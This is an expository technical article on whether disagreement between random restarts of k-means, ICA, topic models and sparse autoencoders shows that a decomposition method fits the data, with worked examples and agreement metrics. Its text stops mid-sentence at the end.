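# Disagreement between optimizer restarts as a test of whether a decomposition method applies

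## Decomposition methods, restarts and the idea of the check

A decomposition method describes data using a limited set of learned parts. Clustering sorts data points into groups, independent component analysis separates mixed signals, topic models find themes in collections of documents, and sparse autoencoders break a neural network's internal activity into features. All of them start their search from random values, so two runs on the same data can return different parts. One can take such disagreement as a sign that the method does not suit the data.

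A recent example involves sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two SAEs on activations from the model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 dictionary entries, and only the random seed for the initial weights differed. The two dictionaries had just 42% of their features in common. A researcher who treated one SAE's dictionary as a list of the concepts inside Pythia would therefore have got a largely different list from another seed.

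### What the four methods optimize

A component is one part that a method learns, such as a cluster, an independent component, a topic or a feature. The methods differ in their criteria for a good set of components.

In k-means clustering, the analyst chooses a number K, and the algorithm looks for K centres that minimize the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre, (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − cₖ‖², where the xᵢ are the n data points and the cₖ are the centres. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, gives the usual procedure, which repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, until nothing changes. The randomness comes from the initial positions of the K centres.

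Independent component analysis (ICA) separates recordings in which several sources overlap, such as those from scalp electrodes that each pick up a weighted sum of activity from many brain areas. The model is x = As, where x is the recording, s the hidden sources and A an unknown table of mixing weights. According to Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, most algorithms first "whiten" the data with a linear transformation that removes all correlations and gives every direction the same variance. This step involves no chance and leaves only a rotation unknown. The algorithm then looks for the rotation that makes the recovered sources as independent of one another as possible. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) measures the remaining dependence by a quantity that is zero exactly when the sources are independent, and shows that minimizing it amounts to minimizing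 the sum of the sources' separate entropies. No formula gives the best rotation, so algorithms search for it numerically, usually from a random start.

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in which a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model assumes that each document is generated by drawing a mixture of topics and then, for every word position, drawing a topic from that mixture and a word from that topic. Fitting the model means finding topics and mixtures that make the observed words probable, given a chosen number of topics. The exact calculation is intractable, as *Reliability of Topic Modeling* (2024) notes, so analysts use approximations. *LDAPrototype* (Rieger, Jentsch and Rahnenführer, 2024) uses one called collapsed Gibbs sampling, which gives every word in the corpus a topic, commonly at random, and then passes over the words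 many times. On each pass it redraws each word's topic, favouring topics that are already common in that document and for that word. This is sampling rather than optimization, but the result still depends on the first assignments because later passes reinforce early chance patterns.

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, z = σ(Eh + e), most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list, ĥ = Dz + d. Each column of D is a decoder vector, which represents one feature. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². The older variant uses the ReLU function for σ, which sets negative values to zero, and keeps z sparse by adding a penalty on the total size of its entries (the L1 penalty). The TopK variant keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. In their main experiment on the language model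 GPT-2, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used 16,384 features with k = 64, so each reconstruction used at most 64 decoder vectors. The random starting values are the initial weights.

### Why the starting values matter

All four searches work by small improvements, so they can end in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one may exist. Suppose the data form two well-separated groups and the analyst asks k-means for three clusters. One group will get two of the three starting centres, and centres tend to stay in the group where they started, so that group ends up split in two. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg, 2009) proves this for a mixture of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) groups. If the starting centres are placed suitably, about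 half of all runs split one group and about half split the other, whereas runs with two centres agree.

Some differences between runs do not matter, such as which cluster is numbered 1 and which is numbered 2. In ICA, doubling a source and halving its mixing weights, or flipping the sign of both, leaves the predicted recording unchanged. In the ICA tutorial's two-source example, the best rotation is 45 degrees, and every further quarter turn does equally well because it only swaps the sources and reverses signs. The entries of an SAE dictionary have no natural order either. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling the encoder's rows, and the decoder's columns to match, gives the same function with very different-looking weights. ReLU SAEs could also vary in scale, but the standard training recipe prevents this by fixing the length of the decoder vectors at one. Song, Muhamed and colleagues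 (2025), in *Position*, therefore call two dictionaries equivalent if, after reordering, each vector in one is a non-zero multiple of its partner in the other. Disagreement means the difference that remains after such a matching.

### The argument behind the check

A method is applicable to a data set when the data meet its assumptions well enough that there is a definite right answer and the method can find it. "Well enough" matters here. Hyvärinen reports that ICA often recovers the sources quite well even when they are far from independent, so a violated assumption does not by itself make a method inapplicable. With this definition the check is a short argument:

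1. If the method applies, there is one definite answer, up to order, sign and scale. (Uniqueness)
2. A working optimizer finds that answer from any starting values. (The optimizer premise)
3. So if the method applies and the optimizer works, restarts agree.
4. If restarts keep disagreeing, then either the method does not apply or the optimizer does not work.

The conclusion is an "either/or", and people who use the check tend to drop the second half.

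Uniqueness has formal support in special cases. Dutta, Vijayaraghavan and Wang (2017), in *Clustering Stable Instances of Euclidean k-means*, study data whose best clustering stays the same when every point is moved slightly, and such data have exactly one best k-means solution. ICA and sparse dictionaries also have uniqueness theorems, under stricter conditions. In interpretability, uniqueness is more of a hope. Paulo and Belrose ran their experiment to test it, observing that plans to list all the features in a model seem to presuppose a "unique, objective decomposition". Song and colleagues likewise hold that anyone who wants a canonical set of features needs runs to agree before asking whether the set is complete.

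The boldest defence of the optimizer premise is the slogan that clustering is "either easy or pointless". Daniely, Linial and Saks (2012), in *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter*, call a partition good if every cluster holds at least a fixed share of the data and every point is closer, on average and by a fixed factor, to its own cluster than to any other. They prove that an algorithm can find all such partitions in time polynomial in the number of points. This supports the check less than it seems to, because the algorithm tries every way of dividing a small sample instead of improving on a random start as k-means does. The theorem also weakens uniqueness, since a data set can have several good partitions, although their number is bounded.

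Ben-David (2015) reviewed this line of work in *Clustering is Easy When ... What?* and concluded that the theory was far from establishing the slogan. One result he examined guarantees an efficient search with many clusters only if points lie, on average, at least 200 times closer to their own centre than the two nearest centres lie to each other. Few real data sets meet this condition. Only one of the results he surveyed dealt with a variant of the k-means procedure that people use in practice.

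Objections to the check target different premises, and several target uniqueness. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even when individual SAE features do not recur across runs, they still span much the same subspace in each run, so the runs match at a coarser level than the single feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding to argue more generally that a network's stable organization may lie at a different level from the components a researcher began with.

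Another objection is that a method can be useful even if it has no unique answer. Engineers use k-means to compress signals by replacing each value with the nearest of K code values. Ben-David notes that such uses have no target clustering, and that having several near-optimal solutions does not make any of them less useful. Paulo and Belrose end up close to this view of SAEs, whose features they regard as a pragmatically useful way to divide up activation space. The objection does not dispute the logic of the check, but it implies that a method that is "not applicable", in the strict sense defined above, can still be worth using when the user does not need a definite answer. That seems right for compression, but it is much harder to accept for a researcher who wants to report what a model represents.

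The optimizer premise has a simpler problem, which is that the search can fail. Most ICA algorithms improve a random first guess step by step, and Hyvärinen stresses that they are not guaranteed to reach the best solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their SAEs to the many local optima of the loss function. They also found that ReLU SAEs were more consistent across restarts than TopK SAEs at the same level of sparsity, which suggests that at least part of the disagreement comes from how the features are learned rather than from the activations.

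Agreement between restarts does not prove that the method applies. Restarts should agree if it does, but they can also agree for other reasons, such as an optimizer making the same mistake from every start. Von Luxburg gives an example with three equally large groups of points, two of them somewhat closer together. When k-means is set to find two clusters, it merges the closer pair nearly every time, so the runs agree even though the number of clusters is wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tested topic models on artificial documents generated by LDA's own random process, so the true topics were known. The fitted topics generally resembled one another across runs more than they resembled the true topics, even though the data met the model's main assumptions by construction.

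A similar asymmetry appears in work on neural samplers, networks that learn to draw examples from a probability distribution. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes a check for whether additional restarts keep finding regions of the distribution that earlier ones missed. New regions show that the earlier coverage was incomplete, but the paper does not treat a run as trustworthy just because no new regions appear.

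### Restarts, resampling and changed settings

A restart reruns the same method on the same data and settings, with a different random seed for the initial values. Resampling reruns it on a different sample, either a bootstrap sample, drawn from the original data with replacement, or the other half of a split data set. Hyvärinen uses bootstrapping to assess statistical reliability, meaning whether a component could be due to chance in the data, and many starting points to assess computational reliability, meaning whether the algorithm got stuck.

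Von Luxburg distinguishes "jittering", where new samples slightly shift the boundaries of a clustering, from "jumping", where new starting values lead the algorithm to a different local optimum. She suspects that jumping does more to make k-means unstable, because two local optima usually differ more than two slightly shifted versions of one solution.

In practice, restarts often change the data sample as well as the initial weights. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reported that their SAE training was robust to two seeds, but the seed set both the initial weights and the choice of text. Agreement under both changes is, if anything, stronger evidence of robustness than agreement under one. But if the runs had disagreed, nobody could have told whether the optimizer or the sample was the cause.

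The opposite mistake is to compare runs that share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialized every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection with the same seed. An earlier study had matched features well between neighbouring layers of that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared initialization.

The check requires runs with the same settings. A run with 20 topics and a run with 50 solve different problems, so a mismatch between them doesn't show whether either solution is definite. Methods that choose the number of clusters, K, by stability try several values of K, but they compute each score from runs that share one value. Rieger and colleagues suspect that tuning the settings until restarts agree favours settings that yield high agreement on any corpus.

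### Four possible outcomes

Runs agree or disagree, and the method applies or does not, which gives four cases.

| | The method applies | The method does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs agree** | Correct pass, provided the shared answer is right. Example: k-means with K = 2 on two well-separated groups | **False reassurance.** Example: k-means with K = 2 that merges the same two of three groups every time |
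| **Runs disagree** | **False alarm.** Example: ICA runs that get stuck in different local optima although the sources are independent and non-Gaussian | Correct warning. Example: k-means with K = 3 on two well-separated groups |

A false alarm occurs when runs disagree even though the method applies. The analyst loses a usable result, though more computation or a better optimizer can sometimes fix the problem. False reassurance occurs when runs agree even though the method does not apply or its answer is wrong, as with the topic models that gave consistent results without recovering the true topics. More restarts do not fix this, because every run shares the same error. With real data, an analyst sees only which row of the table a result falls in. Finding the column requires data with a known answer or evidence other than the runs themselves.

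## Why repeated runs disagree

When restarts disagree, the final loss of each run gives further evidence about the cause. The loss is the quantity the method minimizes. For a topic model, the probability of the observed words plays the same role. If two runs return different components and one has a clearly lower loss, the other has not found the best solution, so the disagreement is at least partly due to the search. If the losses are equal, the data may allow several equally good answers. Comparing losses should therefore be the first step after a disagreement, and it takes almost no extra work because the runs already exist.

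### Four clusters on a rectangle

As an example, we can run k-means with k = 2 on four tight clusters at the corners of a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each cluster as a single point, at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and sum the squared distances instead of averaging them.

One solution pairs the points that share a short side, the two on the left and the two on the right. Each point is then ½ from its centre, so the sum of squared distances is 4 × (½)² = 1. The other solution pairs the points that share a long side, the two at the bottom and the two at the top. Each point is then 1 from its centre, and the sum is 4.

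K-means can stop at either pairing. In the long-side pairing, the centres sit at (1, 0) and (1, 1). Every point has a squared distance of 1 to its own centre and 2 to the other, so no point changes cluster and no centre moves. If the algorithm starts from two of the four points chosen at random, there are six possible starts. The two starts that use both ends of a short side lead to the bad pairing, and the other four lead to the good one. So a run fails one time in three, and two runs disagree with probability 4/9, even though the best solution is unique. Stretching the rectangle to a width of 10 doesn't change these probabilities, although the total squared distance is then 1 for the good pairing and 100 for the bad one.

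The problem is visible in the losses here, and the remedy is to run several starts and keep the one with the lowest loss. With ten starts, the chance that all of them miss the best pairing is about 1 in 59,000. Two analysts who both do this will almost certainly find the same two clusters, even though the data contain four.

Now shrink the width to 1, so that the rectangle becomes a square. Both pairings cost 1. Runs will return one or the other, and keeping the cheapest no longer helps because neither is cheaper. (A start from opposite corners can also stop at a split of three points against one, which costs 4/3, so the square has poor local optima as well as a tie.)

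Von Luxburg distinguishes an idealized k-means, which always finds the global optimum, from the actual algorithm, which in general does not. Both are unstable on the square, but only the actual algorithm is unstable on the rectangle.

### What the losses can and cannot settle

| Cause of disagreement | Losses of the runs | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Poor local optimum | Differ | Keeping the best of many starts restores agreement |
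| Unfinished training | Still falling, or already level | Agreement is still rising at the last checkpoint |
| Tied solutions | Equal, though the components differ | A better search does not help |
| Too many or too few components | Often close | Agreement improves when the number changes |
| Failed assumptions | Often close, and all high | No run fits well, however long it trains |

Losses should count as equal within a tolerance, because exact ties are rare in real data. *Stability of K-Means Clustering* (Rakhlin and Caponnetto, 2006) shows that if the underlying distribution has a single best k-means solution, the best solution for a sample stays much the same even when all the data are replaced. If the distribution has several best solutions, the sample's solution can become unstable once the number of replaced points is on the order of √n, or roughly 100 out of 10,000. If replacing that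 few points could reverse which of two solutions has the lower loss, the two are tied for practical purposes.

Two runs can also have equal losses because both are equally bad. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves that SAEs have local optima with a loss above the minimum. In its smallest example, an SAE has two dictionary entries, can use only one at a time, and has to represent two features. If one entry responds more strongly to both features, it fires for both, and its best decoder vector is a weighted average of the two. The other entry never fires, and gradient descent cannot escape this arrangement. In a dictionary with thousands of entries, different seeds could merge different features and still end with nearly the same total loss. Equal losses are therefore evidence of a tie only if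 there is reason to think they are close to the lowest possible loss.

*PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs with different seeds on each of a set of networks that solve differential equations. It found a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features and interpreted the runs as different but equally valid decompositions. Low similarity does not establish this, because runs stuck in different poor local optima would also match badly. Supporting that interpretation would require showing that the runs fit equally well and that none of them could fit much better.

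### Unfinished training

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-160M and compared runs throughout training. Agreement between runs rose steadily for all seven. For BatchTopK, a variant that selects the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs, it was still rising after 250,000 steps, so a comparison at that point understates how reproducible the variant can be. Reconstruction can level off while agreement is still rising, so the trend in agreement across several checkpoints is a better guide than the loss.

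Longer training does not always make runs agree more. In a small simulation by the same group, the similarity score of ReLU SAEs peaked at 0.72, where 1 means identical dictionaries, and then fell to 0.63.

### Tied solutions and the Gaussian rotation problem

ICA provides the cleanest example of a tie. After whitening, only a rotation of the sources remains unknown. Suppose there are two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, both Gaussian with variance 1. Rotating them by an angle φ gives

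u = s₁ cos φ + s₂ sin φ and v = −s₁ sin φ + s₂ cos φ.

The covariance of u and v is −cos φ sin φ + sin φ cos φ = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are independent for every angle φ. Every rotation is therefore an equally good solution for ICA, and more data cannot show which one recovers the original sources.

An ICA program will return an answer whether or not it is reliable, as Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues point out in *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information*. They propose testing reliability from a single run by remixing the recovered components in pairs and measuring how much the dependence between them grows. A steep increase means the solution is reliable, while little change means other rotations would have done almost as well.

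In a finite sample, the measured dependence always varies slightly with angle because chance makes some angles look better than others. Restarts may scatter over these angles, which is the useful outcome, or they may all settle on the same one. In the second case, their agreement is due to chance in the sample, and only resampling can reveal this.

*A simple and objective method for reproducible resting state network (RSN) detection* (Pendse, Borsook and Becerra, 2011) summarizes known theorems showing that the mixing weights are identifiable if at most one source is Gaussian. If more than one is, the weights of the non-Gaussian sources are still identifiable. With five non-Gaussian sources and two Gaussian ones, a good optimizer should therefore return the same five components in every run, and only the other two may vary.

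SAEs can have ties of a similar sort, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed with simulated features that share a few dimensions.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity can rule out ties. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) considered data of the form y = Aa, where A is a dictionary with m columns and each code a has at most k non-zero entries. They asked when the data determine both A and the codes. Their main requirement, the spark condition, is that Aa = Aa′ implies a = a′ for any two such codes. This is the same as requiring every 2k columns of A to be linearly independent, because the difference between two codes has up to 2k non-zero entries. Two identical columns would break the condition, since a code could use either.

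With k = 1, the condition only requires that no two columns are parallel. Every data point is then a multiple of a single column, so it is easy to see why the dictionary is unique. For larger k, the proof is harder and the data must cover many combinations of columns. With probability one, k + 1 random codes for each of the C(m, k) ways to choose k columns out of m are enough. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with k-sparse codes must then equal A, up to the order and scale of the columns. This holds without assuming that the other dictionary meets the spark condition.

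Song and colleagues adapted this result to TopK SAEs. Two such SAEs must learn the same dictionary if four assumptions hold:

- Each code has exactly k non-zero entries. The TopK rule ensures this.
- The reconstruction error is close to zero. An analyst can measure it.
- If the decoder turns a k-sparse code into an activation, the encoder turns that activation back into the same code. An analyst can check this approximately, and it implies the spark condition.
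- The data contain the required variety of codes. Nobody can verify this from a finite sample, because it concerns the process that generated the data.

Their toy simulation has 16 features and k = 3, which allows only 560 combinations, so 50,000 data points cover each about 89 times. TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary with a similarity of 0.97. For language models, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 512 million tokens with 4,096 entries and k = 40, which allows more than 10⁹⁶ combinations. Hillar and Sommer's counts are sufficient rather than necessary, but 512 million tokens falls far short of them. Reconstruction error was not close to zero either, at 0.166 for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M with inputs scaled to length one. The theorem therefore shows that a large dictionary *can* be unique, but it does not guarantee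 that a given SAE's dictionary is. Song and colleagues accept this and treat high agreement on real activations only as empirical evidence.

Nelson and colleagues proved an approximate version under weaker assumptions. The reconstruction error must be small, and the columns active on pairs of actual inputs must be nearly orthogonal, which one can measure. The data must also be varied. In particular, no two features can always occur together, because an SAE could then replace their vectors with two mixtures of them and do equally well. Under these conditions, two SAEs agree up to an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

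They also proved that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on the same input. On Pythia-160M, the dictionaries of two TopK SAEs had a mean similarity of 0.81, but of the features active on an input in either run, only 40% were active in both. A researcher who wants to know which features a given prompt activates therefore needs the codes to agree across runs, as well as the dictionaries.

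### When a good clustering is unique

For k-means, a low enough loss can prove that a clustering is unique up to small changes. *The Uniqueness of a Good Optimum for K-Means* (Meilă, 2006) bounds the distance between a given clustering and the unknown best one, provided the data have a low-loss clustering. Meilă stresses in *Good (K-means) clusterings are unique (up to small perturbations)* (2018) that the bounds assume no model of how the data arose. *The Informativeness of K-Means for Learning Mixture Models* (2017) contains a similar lemma: any two clusterings whose losses are close enough to a known lower bound are close to each other. So if two restarts return very different clusterings, at least one must have a loss some way above the lower bound, either because the search failed or because the data do not cluster that well.

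Meilă and Zhang (2021), in *Distribution free optimality intervals for clustering*, give a procedure for bounding how much another clustering could differ from a given one without having a higher loss. Checking every possible clustering would take far too long, so they search a larger convex set that contains them all and that standard solvers can handle. The procedure returns a number ε. If ε is no larger than the smallest cluster's share of the data, every clustering whose loss is no higher differs from the given one on at most a fraction ε of the points.

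For the short-side pairing of the rectangle, ε = 0, which proves that no other division into two clusters has as low an objective value. For either pairing on the square, ε = ½, the largest possible distance between two divisions into two clusters, so the bound is useless, as it should be when two solutions tie. A run stuck at the long-side pairing of the rectangle also gets no useful bound, because a very different solution has a lower objective value.

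Such a bound is stronger evidence than agreement between restarts, and it needs only one run. But Meilă and Zhang fix the number of clusters in advance, so the rectangle passes the test with two clusters even though it has four. Failing to get a bound is also inconclusive, because the convex set may be too loose an approximation.

### Too many or too few components

Song and colleagues simulated SAEs with too many entries and with too few. With 160 entries for 80 true features, the learned features matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The paper attributes this to selection ambiguity, meaning that several learned features can match one true feature well, and different runs end up with different ones. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, since the comparison with the truth counts only the best 80 matches, while the comparison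 between runs counts all 160 entries. With 80 entries for 800 true features, similarity fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

Part of the disagreement between the larger SAEs is therefore harmless, because their dictionaries contain the true features along with spare entries that vary from run to run. When a dictionary has too few entries, the disagreement reflects a real loss of information.

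The same dictionary can be too large for common groups of features and too small for rare ones. In another simulation, where some groups were much more common than others, the SAEs gave the common groups more than their proportional share of entries.

Fitting ICA with too many components typically splits a source. Pendse and colleagues cite a theorem that data with q non-Gaussian sources cannot be decomposed exactly into q + 1 non-Gaussian sources. In noisy data, however, ICA can approximate one source as the sum of two new ones with similar time courses. Many such splits are possible, so different runs can produce different ones. Two components with almost the same time course are a sign of a split. With too few components, sources stay mixed together.

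Some neuroscientists argue that there is no correct number of components, because a small number gives a coarse view of the brain, a large number gives a fine one, and both are equally valid. Pendse and colleagues report this argument and reply that too many components still overfit the data and may not generalize to other people. Their reply seems right, and restarts can help here, because a finer view is of little use if it changes with the random seed.

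### A model whose assumptions fail

The uniqueness theorems do not apply if the data do not follow the model. Nelson and colleagues give a clear example, although they present it as a test of improved SAEs. They generated data from 4,096 known features whose activations could be positive or negative. A TopK SAE allows only positive activations, so it needs two opposite vectors to cover each such feature, and with 4,096 entries it could cover only half of the features. The table shows the error and the agreement between runs as they removed the restrictions.

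| SAE variant | Reconstruction error | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, positive activations only | 0.447 | 0.606 |
| Positive and negative activations | 0.318 | 0.935 |
| The same, with a regularizer and a five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The data had a definite sparse structure, but the model could not represent it, so the runs disagreed. The high error was a warning, but an analyst who saw only the disagreement might have concluded that the data had no sparse structure.

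The pattern did not hold on real activations. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder again had the lowest error (0.148), but its runs agreed less than those of the plain TopK SAE (0.797 against 0.813). Nelson and colleagues infer that optimization is now the main obstacle. That may be so, but the result would be much the same if Pythia's activations had no unique sparse dictionary, in which case a better optimizer would not make the runs agree.

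When runs of a wrong model agree, as with two clusters on the rectangle, the loss is a better clue that the model is wrong than a comparison of the runs. In k-means, though, the loss is hard to interpret because adding a cluster never raises the lowest possible loss.

Pendse and colleagues list five reasons why ICA runs differ: failed assumptions, local optima, too many components, noise, and the use of different approximations to measure independence. The last two matter less for restarts in the strict sense, because every restart uses the same noisy data and the same approximation. They can make the search harder but cannot make the runs differ on their own.

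### Four ways an interpretation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places these causes in a wider scheme of four failure modes. The title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because the analysis did not correct for testing many locations. Restarts are much more useful against some of the four failure modes than others.

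Estimation error includes variation in results across seeds, data or settings, and missing statistical corrections. Restarts reveal the part that depends on the seed. Misspecification means that even the best explanation the method can express fits the system poorly. Restarts do not test for this, and the paper measures misspecification by the error that remains at the optimum.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Restarts can reveal it only if they reach different explanations, which they won't do if every run has the same built-in preference. Restarts cannot expose the last failure mode, a mismatch between measure and claim. For instance, a researcher might show that a simple classifier can read a concept from a network's activations and wrongly conclude that the network computes that concept.

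The paper classifies variation across seeds as estimation error, but it also says non-identifiability can make results depend on the optimizer. Both are correct because either can make runs disagree, but the remedies differ. A better search or more data reduces estimation error but not non-identifiability, for which the paper recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations instead of one arbitrary member. An analyst should therefore rerun k-means on the rectangle and keep the pairing with the lower k-means objective, but report both pairings on the square.

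## Matching components and scoring agreement between runs

To score how far two runs disagree, an analyst has to decide which component of one run corresponds to which component of the other, because each run returns its components in an arbitrary order. The analyst also has to decide how similar two components must be to count as the same. Both choices affect the score, so they can affect whether a method passes the check.

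### Comparing clusterings by pairs of points

Comparing clusterings doesn't require matching their clusters. A run's co-membership matrix has a row and a column for each data point, with a 1 where two points share a cluster and a 0 elsewhere. Renumbering the clusters doesn't change the matrix, so two runs found the same clustering exactly when their matrices are identical.

Chacón and Rastrojo (2020), in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size*, divide pairs of items into four types. Let a be the number of pairs together in both clusterings, b and c the numbers together in only one, and d the number apart in both. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two clusterings agree, RI = (a + d)/(a + b + c + d).

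The trouble with the Rand index is that unrelated clusterings can score highly. If two clusterings each divide a large data set into ten equal clusters at random, they agree on about 82% of pairs, mostly because both keep the pair apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI])

Here E[RI] is the expected Rand index when points are shuffled at random among clusters of the same sizes. If one clustering puts a fraction p of all pairs in the same cluster and the other puts a fraction q, then E[RI] = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings, averages 0 under random shuffling, and is negative when two clusterings agree less than expected by chance.

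If the rectangle has a cluster of 25 points at each corner, one run of k-means can stop at the short-side pairing and another at the long-side pairing. Of the 4,950 pairs of points, 1,200 are together in both runs and 1,250 are apart in both, so the Rand index is 0.495. Its expected value is 0.500 and the ARI is −0.01, so the Rand index here isn't evidence of partial agreement. One run's clusters give almost no information about the other's.

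A weakness of the correction is that it treats the cluster sizes as given, because k-means fixes only the number of clusters, and their sizes can differ a lot from run to run. A model of chance that let the sizes vary would give a different baseline.

### Comparing vectors

Independent components, topics and SAE features can all be written as vectors, and the usual measure of similarity between vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. As Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, notes, multiplying either vector by a positive number leaves the cosine unchanged. This suits components whose scale is arbitrary. (For topics, many researchers compare lists of top words instead.)

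Cosines measure angles from the origin, so vectors that share a large offset have high cosines even if they differ in every other respect. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that k-means centres computed from Pythia-160M activations had an average pairwise cosine of 0.36 before subtracting the mean activation and 0.002 after. They raise the problem because some SAE variants build their decoder vectors from such centres. Any dictionary whose vectors stay near the mean of the data will get an inflated agreement score unless the analyst centres the data first.

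Suppose run A and run B each return three components, with these cosines between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **A2** | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| **A3** | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

*Nearest-neighbour matching* matches each component of A to the most similar component in B. The average of these similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity, (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ), where m is the number of components in A. In the example it is (0.98 + 0.75 + 0.74)/3 = 0.823. A2 and A3 both match B2, which the rule allows, and no component matches B3. The score also depends on which run comes first. Matching from B to A gives maxima of 0.98, 0.75 and 0.72, which average 0.817.

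*One-to-one matching* uses each component of B only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A2 with B2, its closest match, would leave A3 with B3 at a cosine of 0.20, for an average of 0.643. Pairing A3 with B2 and A2 with B3 raises the average to (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.74)/3 = 0.813. There are m! ways to pair m components, too many to try one by one when m is large, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with m³. In the largest experiment by Song and colleagues, with 65,536 features, one comparison took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

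Their agreement score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average similarity under this best pairing. For two dictionaries A and B of m vectors each,

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/m) max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|,

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs of runs. The absolute value comes from ICA, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. It is harder to justify for an SAE whose activations cannot be negative, because there a decoder vector and its opposite do different jobs. Paulo and Belrose use the plain cosine.

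The two rules give nearly the same average in the example but can give different counts. With a cutoff of 0.73, nearest-neighbour matching from A finds three shared components, while one-to-one matching finds two, because it pairs A2 with B3 at 0.72 instead of with its nearest neighbour.

The choice of matching rule seems to matter very little for real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found the share of common features essentially unchanged when they replaced the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbours. The Hungarian algorithm had paired most features with their nearest neighbour, except where that neighbour was already matched to another feature. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of matched features under the two rules and found an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. They use nearest neighbours because it takes much less compute, and Brzozowski and Chung also use it to track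 agreement throughout training.

Scores from nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching should differ more when a dictionary has many near-duplicates, because nearest-neighbour matching can match several duplicates to the same component, while one-to-one matching lowers the score for the extra copies.

### Scores for individual components

An average over a whole dictionary cannot show which components to trust. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore compute a reappearance rate for each feature. They choose one run as the anchor and count how many of the N other runs contain a feature close enough to the anchor feature eᵢ:

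p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1{ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ θ }

The term in braces is 1 if run k has a feature with a cosine of at least θ, and 0 otherwise. They set θ to the conventional value of 0.7. ICA researchers use a related per-component index based on grouping the components from all runs.

In their main experiment, which compared each anchor with 95 other runs, the average reappearance rate was about 0.75. About 52% of the features returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5% of them. The dictionary was therefore closer to one in which three quarters of the features always returned and the rest never did than to one in which every feature returned in three quarters of the runs. Both would have the same average, so a researcher who wants to study one particular feature needs to know how often that feature returned.

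PW-MCC has the same limitation. Song and colleagues got a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. When they grouped matched pairs by how often the features fire, the average cosine ranged from 0.514 for the 127 rarest pairs to 0.964 for the 33 most frequent. The rarest pairs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28. So a dictionary with a good overall score can still be unreliable for rare concepts, although some of its rare features will match well.

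A high score also needs a baseline. Even two random dictionaries have a mean maximum cosine above zero, because each vector is matched with the most similar of thousands of candidates. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore reports every stability score next to the score for random dictionaries, computed separately for each measure.

### Two matches of the same feature need not match each other

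A reappearance rate of 1 means that every run has something within a certain angle of the anchor's version of a feature. The runs may still have found different features, because that angle can be large. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. If x and y each lie at that angle from z, on opposite sides, both match z even though they are about 91 degrees apart.

Schubert derives the tightest possible bound:

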